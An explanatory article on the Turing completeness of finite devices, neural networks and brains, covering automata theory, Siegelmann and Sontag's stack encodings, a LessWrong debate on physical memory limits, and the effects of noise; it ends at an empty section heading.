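# Turing completeness of neural networks and brains, and whether a finite system can extend its own memory

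## Turing machines, finite automata and neural networks

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one cell at a time, on an endless tape. A class of systems is Turing-complete, or computationally universal, if it can compute everything that Turing machines can. Researchers have proved this of several kinds of artificial neural network, including the transformers behind current language models, and some writers have claimed it of the human brain. But a brain has a limited number of cells and a computer has a limited number of bits, so neither has an endless tape. Each claim therefore depends on some account of where more memory would come from, such as the digits of a number, new neurons, paper, or text that a model writes for itself. Whether a finite device can count as Turing-complete is disputed.

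### The Turing machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person calculating a number on paper. Because human memory is limited, the person can be in only finitely many conditions, and the paper holds whatever the person can't remember. In Turing's machine, a finite set of states corresponds to the person's conditions, and a tape corresponds to the paper. The tape is divided into squares, each either blank or bearing one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head sits over one square at a time. A table of rules determines, from the current state and the contents of that square, which symbol the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

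A Turing machine with three working states can check whether every bracket in a string of any length is matched, as in (()()). The machine below starts in the state "seek" on the leftmost bracket, with blank squares on either side of the input.

| State | Reads ( | Reads ) | Reads X | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | move right | write X, move left, go to match | move right | move left, go to check |
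| match | write X, move right, go to seek | cannot occur | move left | reject |
| check | reject | cannot occur | move left | accept |

The head moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, moves back to the nearest opening bracket, crosses that out too, and repeats the process. When it reaches the right-hand end, it moves back to check that no opening bracket is left.

Suppose the input is (()) and the head has just crossed out the first closing bracket. The tape now reads ((X), the head is on the second square, and the state is "match". The state, tape contents and head position together make up the machine's configuration. The table and any one configuration determine all the later ones. So a system that imitates a Turing machine needs a way to store a configuration of any size and a way to get from it to the next. Most of the work in proving a neural network Turing-complete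 goes into constructing these two things.

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of all the others if the other machine's table of rules is written on its tape as a string of letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the tape of this universal machine as having two regions, one for the rules of the machine being imitated and one for its successive configurations. At each step, the universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest configuration and writes out the next one, while its own table stays the same. A single finite set of rules is therefore enough for every computation, provided that the tape is long enough and there is no time limit. The entry stresses both conditions, noting that some functions a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

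### What a finite automaton can and cannot do

In 1959 Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, objected that the Turing machine is a poor model of an actual computer because, even for simple calculations, nobody can say in advance how much tape it will use. They studied the finite automaton instead, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It has a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The automaton reads its input once from left to right and answers "yes" if it ends in an accepting state. Leung (2010), in *Regular Languages and Finite Automata*, describes the restriction as having memory whose size does not depend on the length of the input.

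A finite automaton can still process inputs of any length. For example, an automaton with seven states, one for each remainder from 0 to 6, can check whether a number is divisible by 7 by reading its digits from left to right. If the remainder so far is r and the next digit is d, the new remainder is that of 10r + d divided by 7. For 3654 the remainders are 3, 1, 1 and 0, so the number is divisible by 7. A number with a billion digits takes longer to check but needs only the same seven states.

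But no finite automaton can check whether brackets balance at every depth of nesting. If an automaton with r states reads each of the strings made of 1 to r + 1 opening brackets, starting afresh each time, two of them must lead to the same state, because there are more strings than states. Let these two strings have i and j brackets, with i smaller than j. If i closing brackets are added to each, the automaton again ends in the same state for both and gives the same answer, although only the first string is balanced.

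Rabin and Scott give a general test, which they credit to Anil Nerode, for whether a finite automaton can solve a problem. Two beginnings of an input belong to the same class if adding the same continuation to both always leaves them with the same right answer. A finite automaton can solve the problem exactly when the number of classes is finite. Divisibility by 7 has seven classes, while bracket matching has infinitely many, one for each number of brackets still open.

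No finite automaton can handle brackets nested to every depth, because its designer must fix the number of states first, and someone can always write a more deeply nested string than those states can track. An automaton that handles nesting up to a depth of one million is still easy to design, since a counter that goes that high needs only 20 bits.

Letting the automaton reread its input doesn't help either. Rabin and Scott also considered "two-way" automata, whose head can move back and forth over the input without changing it, and found that they can do no more than one-way automata. The machine in the table above also moves in both directions, but it can do more because it writes an X that it can later find again.

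### Machines with limited tape

Between the automaton and the full Turing machine lie the space-bounded machines, which are Turing machines whose tape use stays within some stated function of the input length n. If the bound is a constant, the result is a finite automaton under another name. A machine with 10 states and 20 scratch squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, can be in at most 10 × 20 × 2²⁰ different conditions, about 210 million, and an automaton can have a separate state for each. (The machine may read its input back and forth, but by Rabin and Scott's result that adds nothing.)

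A machine can compute much more under a linear bound, which lets the tape grow to some fixed multiple of n. The bracket checker stays within this bound because it writes only on squares that the input already occupies. A machine with a linear bound is still not Turing complete, because some solvable problems need far more space than any fixed multiple of n. But it does need a supply of squares that grows with the input, which a finite automaton lacks.

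### Two stacks, or one queue

The extra memory need not look like a tape. A stack is a pile from which a machine can take only the top item. Finite control with one stack can match brackets by pushing a token for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. *The Queue Automaton Revisited* (Baeten and Luttik, 2025) gives an example of what it cannot do, which is recognize strings that consist of the same word twice, such as abbabb. The stack returns the first word in reverse, the wrong order for comparing it with the second.

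A machine with two stacks can perform any computation a Turing machine can, and a third stack would add no computational power. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) sketch why two are enough in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*. One stack holds everything on the tape to the left of the head, with the nearest square on top. The other holds the square under the head and everything to its right. To write a symbol, the machine replaces the top of the right-hand stack. To move right, it moves that symbol to the left-hand stack, and to move left it does the reverse. If a stack runs empty, the machine supplies a blank.

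A finite control with a single queue, where symbols join at the back and leave from the front, can also simulate a Turing machine. *On the Boundary between Decidability and Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (2017) gives an argument from a textbook by Dexter Kozen. The queue holds the Turing machine's whole configuration, with a mark at the head's position. For each step of the Turing machine, the queue machine takes out every symbol in turn and puts it back, changing only what lies next to the mark. The head can move left, even though the square to its left has already gone by, because the control can hold back one symbol until it has seen the next. Baeten and Luttik show that a second queue adds no computational power.

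More queues can make the simulation faster, though. With one queue, each step requires a pass through the entire memory. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a conversion in which a one-tape machine that takes t steps and uses s squares becomes a machine with 6k queues that takes roughly t × s^(1/k) steps, for any positive whole number k. For a million squares, 18 queues reduce the work to on the order of a hundred queue steps per original step. The construction uses a kind of queue, defined in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), that loses exactly one symbol and gains exactly one at every step. Such a queue never changes length, so someone must choose a length that suits the computation before it begins. Queues are relevant to language models because a model also adds text at one end and may lose it at the other.

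### Recurrent networks and transformers

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activity, from a weighted sum of the activities of other units. Training sets the weights.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It stores a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and computes the next hidden state from the current one and the next input. Cotterell and colleagues compare this to an automaton moving from state to state. How far the comparison holds depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A hidden state of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible values. Because that number is finite, the network is a finite automaton. If there is no limit on the digits in each number, the hidden state has infinitely many possible values, and Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag used this unlimited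 precision to build a Turing machine out of a recurrent network.

Cotterell and colleagues start from a definition of a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to each symbol that could follow a given text, and to the text ending there. The symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

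Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes all the tokens in its input together, through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from earlier positions, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The context window is the text the model can read when it produces the next token. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on that token unless something puts it back. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers. It lets the model spread a calculation over many runs through its layers, with the partial results stored in the text.

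### One machine or a family

A Turing machine has one table for inputs of every length. A circuit, which is a fixed network of logic gates, has a fixed number of input wires, so it can only take inputs of one length. To handle all lengths, theorists use an infinite family of circuits, one for each input length. Each circuit is finite, but the family can check brackets nested to any depth because longer strings get larger circuits.

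A family of circuits can compute a function that no Turing machine can compute in general. For example, if all Turing machines are numbered, the nth circuit can ignore its input and always output 1 if machine n eventually halts on a blank tape, or always output 0 if it does not. Each circuit is trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the right one for each n. Theorists therefore often require a uniform family, for which a single program prints the right circuit for any n.

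Some theorems about neural networks concern one model with fixed weights, precision and context window. Others concern a scaling family, a series of models whose window or precision grows with the length of the input or computation. If every longer input requires a larger model, something outside the models has to supply the next one.

### Networks of on/off neurons

The theory of finite automata grew partly out of work on the brain. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described nets of neurons that either fire or stay quiet at each tick of a clock. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs, and none of its inhibitory ones, came from neurons that fired one tick earlier. Kleene (1951) found their treatment of nets with loops obscure and worked it out afresh in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a memorandum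 for the RAND Corporation that was published in 1956.

Kleene starts from the fact that a net of N on/off neurons has at most 2^N states, so its present state can distinguish at most 2^N classes of past histories. For 300 neurons, this number exceeds common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, but it is finite, so the bracket argument still applies. Kleene also considered a simple form of learning, in which some connections become effective only after two cells have fired together. This gives each neuron more states, but still a finite number, so the argument applies to these nets too.

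Conversely, Kleene proved that on/off neurons can govern any behaviour that any other finite digital automaton can. According to the online notes *Minsky's neural automata*, Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook has a similar theorem that for any finite-state machine, some neural net can simulate it. Such a net can have one neuron for each pair of a state and an input symbol, which fires when that symbol arrives while the net is in that state. The test for divisibility by 7 then takes 70 neurons, plus ten to signal the incoming digit.

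Kleene's model is a simplification, as the memorandum acknowledges, because it puts all neurons on one clock and assumes that they never misfire. But even without those assumptions, the number of possible states is finite as long as there is a fixed number of parts, each with a fixed number of distinguishable conditions.

McCulloch and Pitts closed with the remark, which they called easy to show but did not prove, that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and the means to act on it can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine can. Without this external tape, a net with loops can compute only some of them. Siegelmann (1991) mentions two other ways past the limit. The number of neurons can grow without bound, or it can stay fixed while their activities take continuous values. The question for any finite network, living or artificial, is which of these three sources of extra memory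 it could actually have.

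## When a finite device counts as Turing-complete

A device with fixed memory has only finitely many possible states, so some finite automaton behaves exactly as it does. On the strict view, real computers and brains are therefore finite automata, and only idealisations such as the Turing machine are Turing-complete. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, rejects this view and classifies machines by the source of their memory limit. On this account, a machine whose design limits its memory is a finite automaton, but a machine that merely runs out of material can still be Turing-complete.

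### The strict view

The number of states in a real computer is finite but very large. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states, since it could store about 165,000 bits. By the same reckoning, a person can fill 100 sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits, in 10^150,000 ways, which is about the number of states of three Manchester computers combined.

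Petersson (2005), in *On the relevance of the neurobiological analogue of the finite-state architecture*, applies the strict view to the brain. Petersson notes that the standard abstract machines, from the finite automaton to the Turing machine, all have a finite control and differ in the memory attached to it. If the brain's short-term and long-term memory are both finite, which Petersson thinks is reasonable to assume, then a finite automaton can in principle reproduce any cognitive function of the brain. Petersson adds that people don't in practice handle unlimited nesting in language, as one would expect of a finite automaton. But a Turing machine with a short tape would also fail on deeply nested sentences, so this limit doesn't show which kind of machine the brain is.

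Turing wrote that most actual computers have only a finite store, but that one can imagine more "being added as required". He called computers with this kind of expandable store "infinitive capacity computers". Only a finite part of the store would exist at any one time.

### Descriptor and device

Akhlaghpour explains what adding storage as required involves by separating a device from its descriptor, the finite specification that fixes which problem the device solves. A computer's descriptor may be a program, while a neural network's includes its units, connections and weights. Akhlaghpour's condition, memory expansion, is that a system can add memory during a computation, or after it receives its input, with no limit set by the descriptor.

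The three-state bracket checker described earlier meets this condition. It needs one square for each bracket and a blank square at each end, so with ten squares of tape it can check strings of up to eight brackets, nested up to four deep. With 100 squares, the same rules can check up to 98 brackets, nested up to 49 deep. The table below compares the checker with an automaton that counts open brackets and with a lookup table that lists every string beside its answer.

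| Method | Entries for up to 8 brackets | Entries for up to 98 brackets | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 12 | 12 | 90 blank squares |
| Finite automaton | 12 (6 states) | 102 (51 states) | 45 states and their rules |
| Lookup table | 510 | about 6 × 10^29 | all the new strings and their answers |

Adding blank paper doesn't extend the lookup table, because someone still has to work out the new answers and write them down. The automaton is much smaller, but it also needs new rules before it can count higher.

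A defender of the strict view can correctly reply that the checker with ten squares is itself a finite automaton, since it can be in at most 3 × 10 × 4^10 conditions, or about 31 million, and an automaton could have a state for each. But anyone who knows the 12 rules can work out what the device would do with 90 more squares, which can't be done from a bare list of the 31 million states and the moves between them. A blog post by egdaylight treats both the Turing machine and the finite-state machine as possible mathematical models of a computer program.

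Extra storage does not make every device Turing-complete. Princeton's *5.3 Universality*, a page of course notes, counts Excel and the Xbox as universal systems, but not an espresso maker or a Tinkertoy computer that MIT students built to play tic-tac-toe. The notes explicitly assume extensible storage, because they treat the Turing machine as a model of computing, not of computers.

Turing completeness requires memory expansion, but Akhlaghpour stresses that memory expansion is not sufficient. For example, a finite control with a single stack can expand its memory but cannot compute everything a Turing machine can.

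### Is running out of memory like running out of energy?

Akhlaghpour defends the criterion by comparing memory with energy and time. The definition of a finite automaton sets no limit on the length of the input, the time available or the energy used, but every physical automaton is limited in all three. A device that tests numbers for divisibility by 7 will wear out or lose power before it finishes a long enough number. If the definition included these limits, the automaton could handle only finitely many inputs and would be no more powerful than a lookup table. Akhlaghpour argues that people who accept the finite automaton as a model of real devices despite these limits should accept the Turing machine too.

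Akhlaghpour also objects to calling Turing machines "infinite". A Turing machine that starts with a short tape and adds a square whenever the head reaches the end can compute everything the usual version can, and its tape is finite at every moment. Akhlaghpour traces part of the confusion to the title of Minsky's 1967 textbook, which divides machines into finite and infinite, although Minsky also thought that practical insight into real computers requires studying infinite machines.

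The comparison with energy isn't perfect. A divisibility checker can run for years on a steady power supply without getting any bigger, but a bracket checker has to keep track of more and more at once. Either it or something attached to it must grow, and a defender of the strict view can call the result a different device. Whether that is right depends on whether the added memory counts as part of the device. A number with a billion digits also takes a lot of paper, but nobody counts that paper as part of the automaton that reads it. If the tape is likewise something the machine uses and not part of the machine, the machine stays the same size.

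### The debate on LessWrong

Noosphere89 (2025) brought the argument to the online forum LessWrong in *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*, which quotes at length from an essay by Akhlaghpour. Akhlaghpour argues that modern computers can be called Turing-equivalent because, if one runs out of memory, the same code will give the right answer on another with more memory.

A commenter called jbash objected that no physical computer meets the usual definition of Turing completeness. A program for a Turing machine never has to allow for running out of tape, but some programs will exhaust the memory of any computer that can be built. In jbash's view, the programming language Lisp is Turing-complete, but a Lisp interpreter on a physical computer isn't, because a list that keeps growing will eventually crash it.

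Noosphere89 answered that the question is whether the same code would keep working if its users could increase memory, time and reliability indefinitely. jbash thinks this question is of little interest because nobody has that ability or ever will. For jbash, a useful sense of "can" has to take into account the resources required, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker won't perform more than a certain number of operations in the time available.

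The definition leaves out limits on time and memory, however, because a memory limit would mix up problems that need a bigger computer with problems that no program can solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a function is not Turing-computable, Turing machines lack the machinery for it, not the space or time.

Another commenter, β-redex, stated the strict view mathematically. A computer with n bits of storage, counting its memory, disks and registers together, has 2^n states, and a fixed rule takes it from each state to the next. After 2^n steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. So a program could determine whether any program on this computer will halt, though none can do so for Turing machines in general. The argument is correct but has little practical value for predicting what a computer will do,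 because the Manchester computer might have to run for about 10^50,000 steps.

Noosphere89 conceded that if the number of available atoms is finite, an automaton could in principle replace the universal computer, but said that its software would work only up to a set memory limit and that anyone with a larger problem would have to rebuild it. Noosphere89 also told jbash that their disagreement was basically about whether to define "Turing-complete" to include machines whose only memory limit is physical.

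One of jbash's objections goes beyond definitions and concerns how much memory a processor can address. The 6502, a processor found in early home computers, identifies each byte of memory by a 16-bit address, so a program can directly address only 65,536 bytes (64 kilobytes), however many memory chips are installed. This limit comes from the processor's instructions and wiring, not from a shortage of material. If the instructions and wiring are part of the descriptor, the 6502 with ordinary memory fails Akhlaghpour's own test, and so does a processor with 64-bit addresses, although its limit is about 18 billion gigabytes.

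In reply, Noosphere89 pointed to high-level languages such as Lisp, and to demonstrations that a tiny part of the instruction set of common PC processors, in one case only an instruction for copying data, is enough for any computation. These demonstrations show which instructions a computer needs when it has enough memory, but they don't make its addresses any longer. Lisp is a better example, because a Lisp program need not mention the length of an address and so can run unchanged on a later computer with longer ones. The same computer can therefore meet Akhlaghpour's criterion if the descriptor is the Lisp program, but not if it is the processor's wiring.

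### Why a tape needs no addresses

The difficulty with addresses also applies to theoretical machines. The blog post *Subtleties of Turing machines* shows that a finite control with endless memory isn't a Turing machine if it has to name each cell directly.

Suppose the cells are numbered and, at each step, the control's state and the symbol it has just read determine the number of the next cell. With q states and s symbols there are only q × s combinations, so the machine can use at most q × s cells, even if there are infinitely many. For the bracket checker, which has three states and four symbols, the limit is 12.

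More elaborate arithmetic would not help. A second Turing machine could compute the address, starting on a blank tape each time, but if it receives only the control's state and the current symbol, it can perform only q × s different calculations. The control also cannot use the cells it reaches to get to new ones, because it reads one symbol at a time and the q × s combinations already include every possible symbol.

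The solution is to calculate the next address from the present one. "One square to the right" means the same thing everywhere on the tape, so the rules need only two kinds of move, and after a million moves the head can be a million squares away. No state of the control stores the number one million, because the head's position already records it. A Turing machine therefore has a second unlimited memory in addition to the symbols on its tape. (That memory is not enough by itself, since a two-way automaton also has a movable head.)

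Programmers who simulate a Turing machine often store the tape as a numbered list and the head's position as an integer. If the integer has a fixed number of bits, the program can again address only a limited number of cells. Some languages, including Lisp and Python, avoid this limit with integers that can grow. A machine with two stacks avoids it too, since it only ever uses the top of each. The post also mentions a physical solution, marking the place on a paper tape with a block of wood. The user needs a reliable supply of paper and must be willing to follow the block however far it moves.

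Even the 6502 can pass Akhlaghpour's test if someone attaches a tape drive. The program needs only commands to read, write and move one square left or right, and none of these contains an address, so the tape can be any length. The 64 kilobytes of memory serve as the finite control. In the LessWrong debate, jbash anticipated this and objected that the amount of tape would still have a hard limit, but Akhlaghpour deliberately excludes limits on supply from the criterion.

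### Who adds the memory

The claim that a system can expand its memory is ambiguous about what does the expanding. In the most demanding sense, the system builds new storage itself. Akhlaghpour's examples are a network that grows new neurons during a computation and a cell that makes new molecules. DNA and RNA are especially suitable because a cell can lengthen their strands one unit at a time, and Akhlaghpour theorizes that cells compute with RNA in this way. Such a system still takes in matter and energy from outside, but its own rules govern how the storage is built.

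A system may also use storage that already exists around it. Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating on paper, who decides when to take another sheet but doesn't make the paper.

Akhlaghpour's examples include cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells that each change according to the state of their neighbours. A pattern gains memory by spreading into the cells around it. The descriptor can specify the initial pattern and the rules without giving the size of the grid. Akhlaghpour suggests that neural networks might similarly draw on a large reservoir of dormant units. The memory in use would then grow while the total stayed the same, so this counts as memory expansion only if the descriptor doesn't fix the size of the reservoir.

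In the weakest sense, someone else upgrades the system, for example by moving a program to a larger computer, as in the essay that Noosphere89 quoted. Turing also wrote of modifying a computer so that it has enough storage. Princeton's notes suggest imagining a service contract for ordering more memory over the Internet, and *Subtleties of Turing machines* proposes a similar arrangement with a paper factory. A machine that places the order itself and can wait for the delivery is recruiting storage, whereas an owner who buys a bigger computer after a program crashes is upgrading the system.

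Akhlaghpour counts modern computers as physical versions of universal machines, even though their memory is limited. But when a laptop fills its memory and disk, the program typically stops and a person has to step in. So even if the laptop's design, or the language it runs, is Turing-complete, the laptop may be unable to add to its own memory. Likewise, an argument that a brain's design sets no limit on memory would not show that the brain can obtain more.

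The contents of an upgrade also matter. Someone can supply blank tape without knowing anything about the computation, but whoever supplies new weights or rules may be doing part of it, just as someone who picks the right circuit for each input length can do all of it. A scaling family of neural networks therefore meets the criterion only if a single finite procedure produces every larger network, and that procedure is then the descriptor.

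### Garrison's proposal

Garrison (2024) takes a different approach in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?* and argues that a system is Turing-complete if its memory has two abilities. The first, "recursive state maintenance", is the ability to hold a current state and update it step by step without degrading it. The second, "reliable history access", is the ability to look up any earlier state without error, distinguish it from the others and put them all in the right order.

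In the proof, such a system could run a Turing machine without a tape. The system's current state consists of the Turing machine's state, the head's position, the symbol there and the number of steps so far. At each step, the system applies the Turing machine's rule, changes the position by one and uses its history to work out what the new square contains. For example, if the bracket checker's head returns to the third square, the system can find the last step at which the head was there, and the rule used at that step determines the symbol the machine left there. If the head has never been there before, the square still has its original symbol.

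This construction assumes that memory can expand. The position and the step count can grow without limit, so recording the current state takes more and more digits. The history gets longer at every step, even when the head only moves back and forth between two squares. A system with N distinguishable conditions can't tell more than N histories apart, so a finite system will eventually lose the access to its past that the theorem requires. Garrison accepts that standard recurrent networks have limited capacity. The theorem also assumes that the system can find the right record in a history of any length, which a finite control can do only if it has some way around the addressing problem.

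Garrison says the simulation increases space and time by at most a logarithmic factor. The space bound is hard to reconcile with keeping a complete history, which grows with the number of steps. A Turing machine that counts to a million in binary uses about 20 squares but takes more than a million steps, each of which would leave a record.

The abstract also describes the two abilities as necessary, but the proof shows only that they are sufficient. Access to every earlier state can't be necessary in general, because Turing machines don't have it. The bracket checker, for example, writes the same X over opening and closing brackets, so its tape no longer shows which was which.

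## Storing the tape in the digits of a neuron's activity

A network with a fixed number of neurons can expand its memory if their activities can take on more and more digits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, proved that such a network can run a universal Turing machine. Jordan Pollack had already described a universal network, but its neurons multiplied one another's activities, and researchers tended to think that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag's neurons only add up weighted activities, as in ordinary neural networks, and the weights stay the same during the computation.

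### How a number can work as a stack

At each tick of a clock, every neuron in the network computes a weighted sum x of the neurons' activities, adds a constant, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

clip(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x ≤ 1; 1 if x > 1.

All the weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), so anyone can write them down in full.

A finite control with two stacks can do whatever a Turing machine can, so the network only has to imitate two stacks. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, the conference version of a journal article of 1995, store each stack in a single number. If a stack holds the bits w₁, w₂, …, wₙ from the top down, the number is

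q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + … + (2wₙ + 1)/4ⁿ.

In other words, q is a fraction in base 4, in which the digit 1 stands for a 0 on the stack and the digit 3 stands for a 1. An empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, with the 1 on top, has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The operations work on this stack as follows.

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | top = clip(4q − 2) | clip(1.25) = 1 |
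| Test for contents | clip(4q) | clip(3.25) = 1, so not empty |
| Pop | 4q − (2 top + 1) | 3.25 − 3 = 0.25, the stack 0 |
| Push b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 | for b = 1, 0.203125 + 0.75 = 0.953125, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

Multiplying by 4 moves every digit one place to the left, which brings the top digit in front of the point. Subtracting that digit leaves the rest of the stack. Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right and makes room for a new top digit.

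Because the code uses only the digits 1 and 3, it leaves gaps between possible values. A stack with 0 on top has a value of at least 1/4 but less than 1/2, whatever lies underneath. With 1 on top, the value is at least 3/4 but less than 1. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, and 4q − 2 rises from 0 to 1 across that gap, so a single neuron can read the top symbol.

An ordinary binary fraction would not work. A stack holding only a 1 would have the value 0.5, and a stack with a 0 on top of a long run of 1s could have a value arbitrarily close to 0.5. Since a neuron's output changes only gradually with its input, a fixed network could not distinguish all such pairs in a fixed number of steps. A stack of zeros would also have the same value as an empty stack.

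### From stack operations to a network

The network must also apply the right operation at the right time. It could do so by multiplying each result by a control signal that is either 0 or 1, but these neurons can't multiply. Siegelmann and Sontag use negative terms to suppress the unwanted result instead. Suppose a stack should be popped when the signal c is 1 and left alone when c is 0. The rule is

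new q = clip(4q − 2 top + 3c − 4) + clip(q − c).

If c is 1, the first term is the popped stack and the second is 0, because q is less than 1. If c is 0, the first sum is negative, so clipping turns it into 0, and the second term is q. For the stack 1, 0, the rule gives 0.25 when c is 1 and 0.8125 when c is 0.

The remaining neurons record the state of the control and compute its next state. A few extra neurons push the input onto a stack, bit by bit, before the simulation begins. Each step of the stack machine takes four ticks of the network's clock. If the control has s states, the network needs 12s + 50 neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag convert a small universal Turing machine designed by Minsky into a two-stack machine with 84 states, which gives a universal network of 1,058 neurons.

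That estimate was deliberately generous. Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, puts the 1995 version at 886 neurons and cites later work in which only three neurons need graded activities. The rest can be on/off neurons like those of McCulloch and Pitts, which by themselves make only a finite automaton, so all the unlimited memory is in the digits of the three graded activities.

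### What the digits cost

The weights, which are part of the network's descriptor, don't limit how many digits a neuron's activity can have. The mathematical network therefore meets Akhlaghpour's condition for memory expansion, but a chip or program that gives each activity a fixed number of bits does not.

Each symbol on the stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it holds about 26 symbols exactly, and pushing more symbols rounds off the ones at the bottom. The bracket checker described earlier uses two stack entries, or four bits, for each square, because its tape has three symbols besides the blank. With 64-bit activities, each stack could hold 13 squares, enough for a string of 13 brackets.

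Software that stores activities as fractions of any length can run the same network for much longer. But the memory then comes from the computer, which sets aside more bits as the fractions gain digits.

A physical neuron would have to store the digits in something like a voltage or a firing rate. Each extra symbol makes the smallest difference that matters four times smaller. For a stack of 100 symbols, the neuron would have to maintain its activity to about one part in 10^60. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) mentions this objection to simulations of the kind, noting that n squares of tape correspond to a precision of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. (Some proofs about transformers also depend on precision that grows.)

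The original 1991 network needed far more digits. It used three stacks of identical tokens, so each stack was just a count, and it stored a count of s as 1 − 1/2^s. Storing a count of a million this way takes a million bits, whereas writing a million in binary takes 20. Siegelmann and Sontag later noted that this encoding slows the simulation exponentially, a problem the base-4 code removes.

### Storing counts in synapses

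Cabessa applies the older code to synapses, the connections between neurons. The model is based on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a form of learning in which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on which of its two neurons fires first. The synapse's weight rises one level if the sending neuron fires one tick before the receiving neuron, and falls one level if it fires one tick after. The levels are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, where 1 − 1/2ⁿ represents the count n.

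A finite control with two of these counters can simulate any Turing machine. Another synapse, with a fixed number of levels, stores the control's state.

Cabessa built a simulated network of 390 neurons that recognizes strings made of some number of 0s, then the same number of 1s, then the same number of 0s. It accepted 001100 and rejected 0011101. For 001100, the values of its two counting synapses both rose to 0.75 during the first two 0s. One fell back to 0 during the 1s and the other during the final 0s.

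Counts this small need only a few levels, but the general theorem needs infinitely many. A weight stored as a 64-bit number can't go above the level for 53, because the next level rounds to 1. Simulating a Turing machine with two counters also requires enormous counts, because the standard method packs several numbers into one by using them as exponents, as in 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. If a is 1,000, the count is greater than 10^300, and the weight needs more than 10^300 binary digits.

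The model still needs precise activities, because it stores the input string in one neuron's activity with the base-4 code. Cabessa cites evidence that real synapses jump between discrete levels, but this evidence does not support infinitely many levels packed ever closer together. Cabessa also says that real brain circuits certainly do not work by simulating abstract machines, and presents the network as showing what is possible in theory.

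### Real-valued weights

A network with rational weights can compute no more than a Turing machine, because a Turing machine can carry out the same arithmetic. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1993) proved that networks whose weights can be any real numbers, including numbers whose digits no program can generate, can answer every yes-or-no question about strings, given exponential time. These questions include the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve.

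In polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, the networks can solve the same problems as circuit families of polynomial size, a class of problems called P/poly. The circuit families need not be uniform, so they include the earlier family in which the nth circuit outputs whether Turing machine n halts.

The proof encodes an infinite family of circuits in one weight, and every other weight in the network is rational. In that weight's base-9 expansion, the digits 0, 2, 4 and 6 describe the circuits, and the digit 8 marks where each description begins. For an input of length n, a group of 16 neurons shifts the digits along until it reaches the nth 8, then copies the description of the nth circuit. Another part of the network, with fewer than 1,000 neurons, runs that circuit on the input.

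Whoever set the weight would already have had to know which Turing machines halt, so the network doesn't work this out itself. A weight with endless digits that follow no rule also can't be specified finitely, so such a network has no descriptor in the sense used here.

Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a way to model physical systems. They argue that a resistance or a friction coefficient may not be a computable number but still affects how the system behaves in the long run. They acknowledge that rational values would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite period, and they prove that the results of the first T steps depend only on a number of digits proportional to T. A network with rational weights can therefore do anything that a network with real weights does in a finite time, so no experiment could show that a device has the extra power of real weights.

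### Noise

The simulations of Turing machines assume that activities are exact. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that their networks tolerate some error, since for any number of steps T, a small enough error leaves the first T steps unaffected. But a longer computation may require a smaller error. Each pop multiplies an existing error by four, so an error of one millionth in a stack's value grows to 0.26 after nine pops, which is wider than the gap between the values that encode a 0 and those that encode a 1.

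Noise that stays the same size, however small, is much more damaging. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that it reduces analog networks to finite automata, because a network whose activities stay within a limited range can then reliably distinguish only finitely many states. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) describes similar results for continuous systems in general. Under uniform noise, these systems become practically indistinguishable from random processes with finitely many states.

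With some kinds of noise, a network can't even do everything a finite automaton can. Maass and Sontag showed in 1999 that if every neuron has Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, a network can reliably recognize only patterns that depend on a fixed number of the most recent symbols. Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, so at every step there is some chance that it wipes out what the network has stored. Such a network could test whether a decimal number is divisible by 5, which depends only on the last digit, but it could not reliably test numbers of every length for divisibility by 7, which a finite automaton can do. The theorem covers inputs of unlimited length, however, so a network with very little noise could still be reliable on any number people are likely to give it.

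### Structural stability and Moore's conjecture

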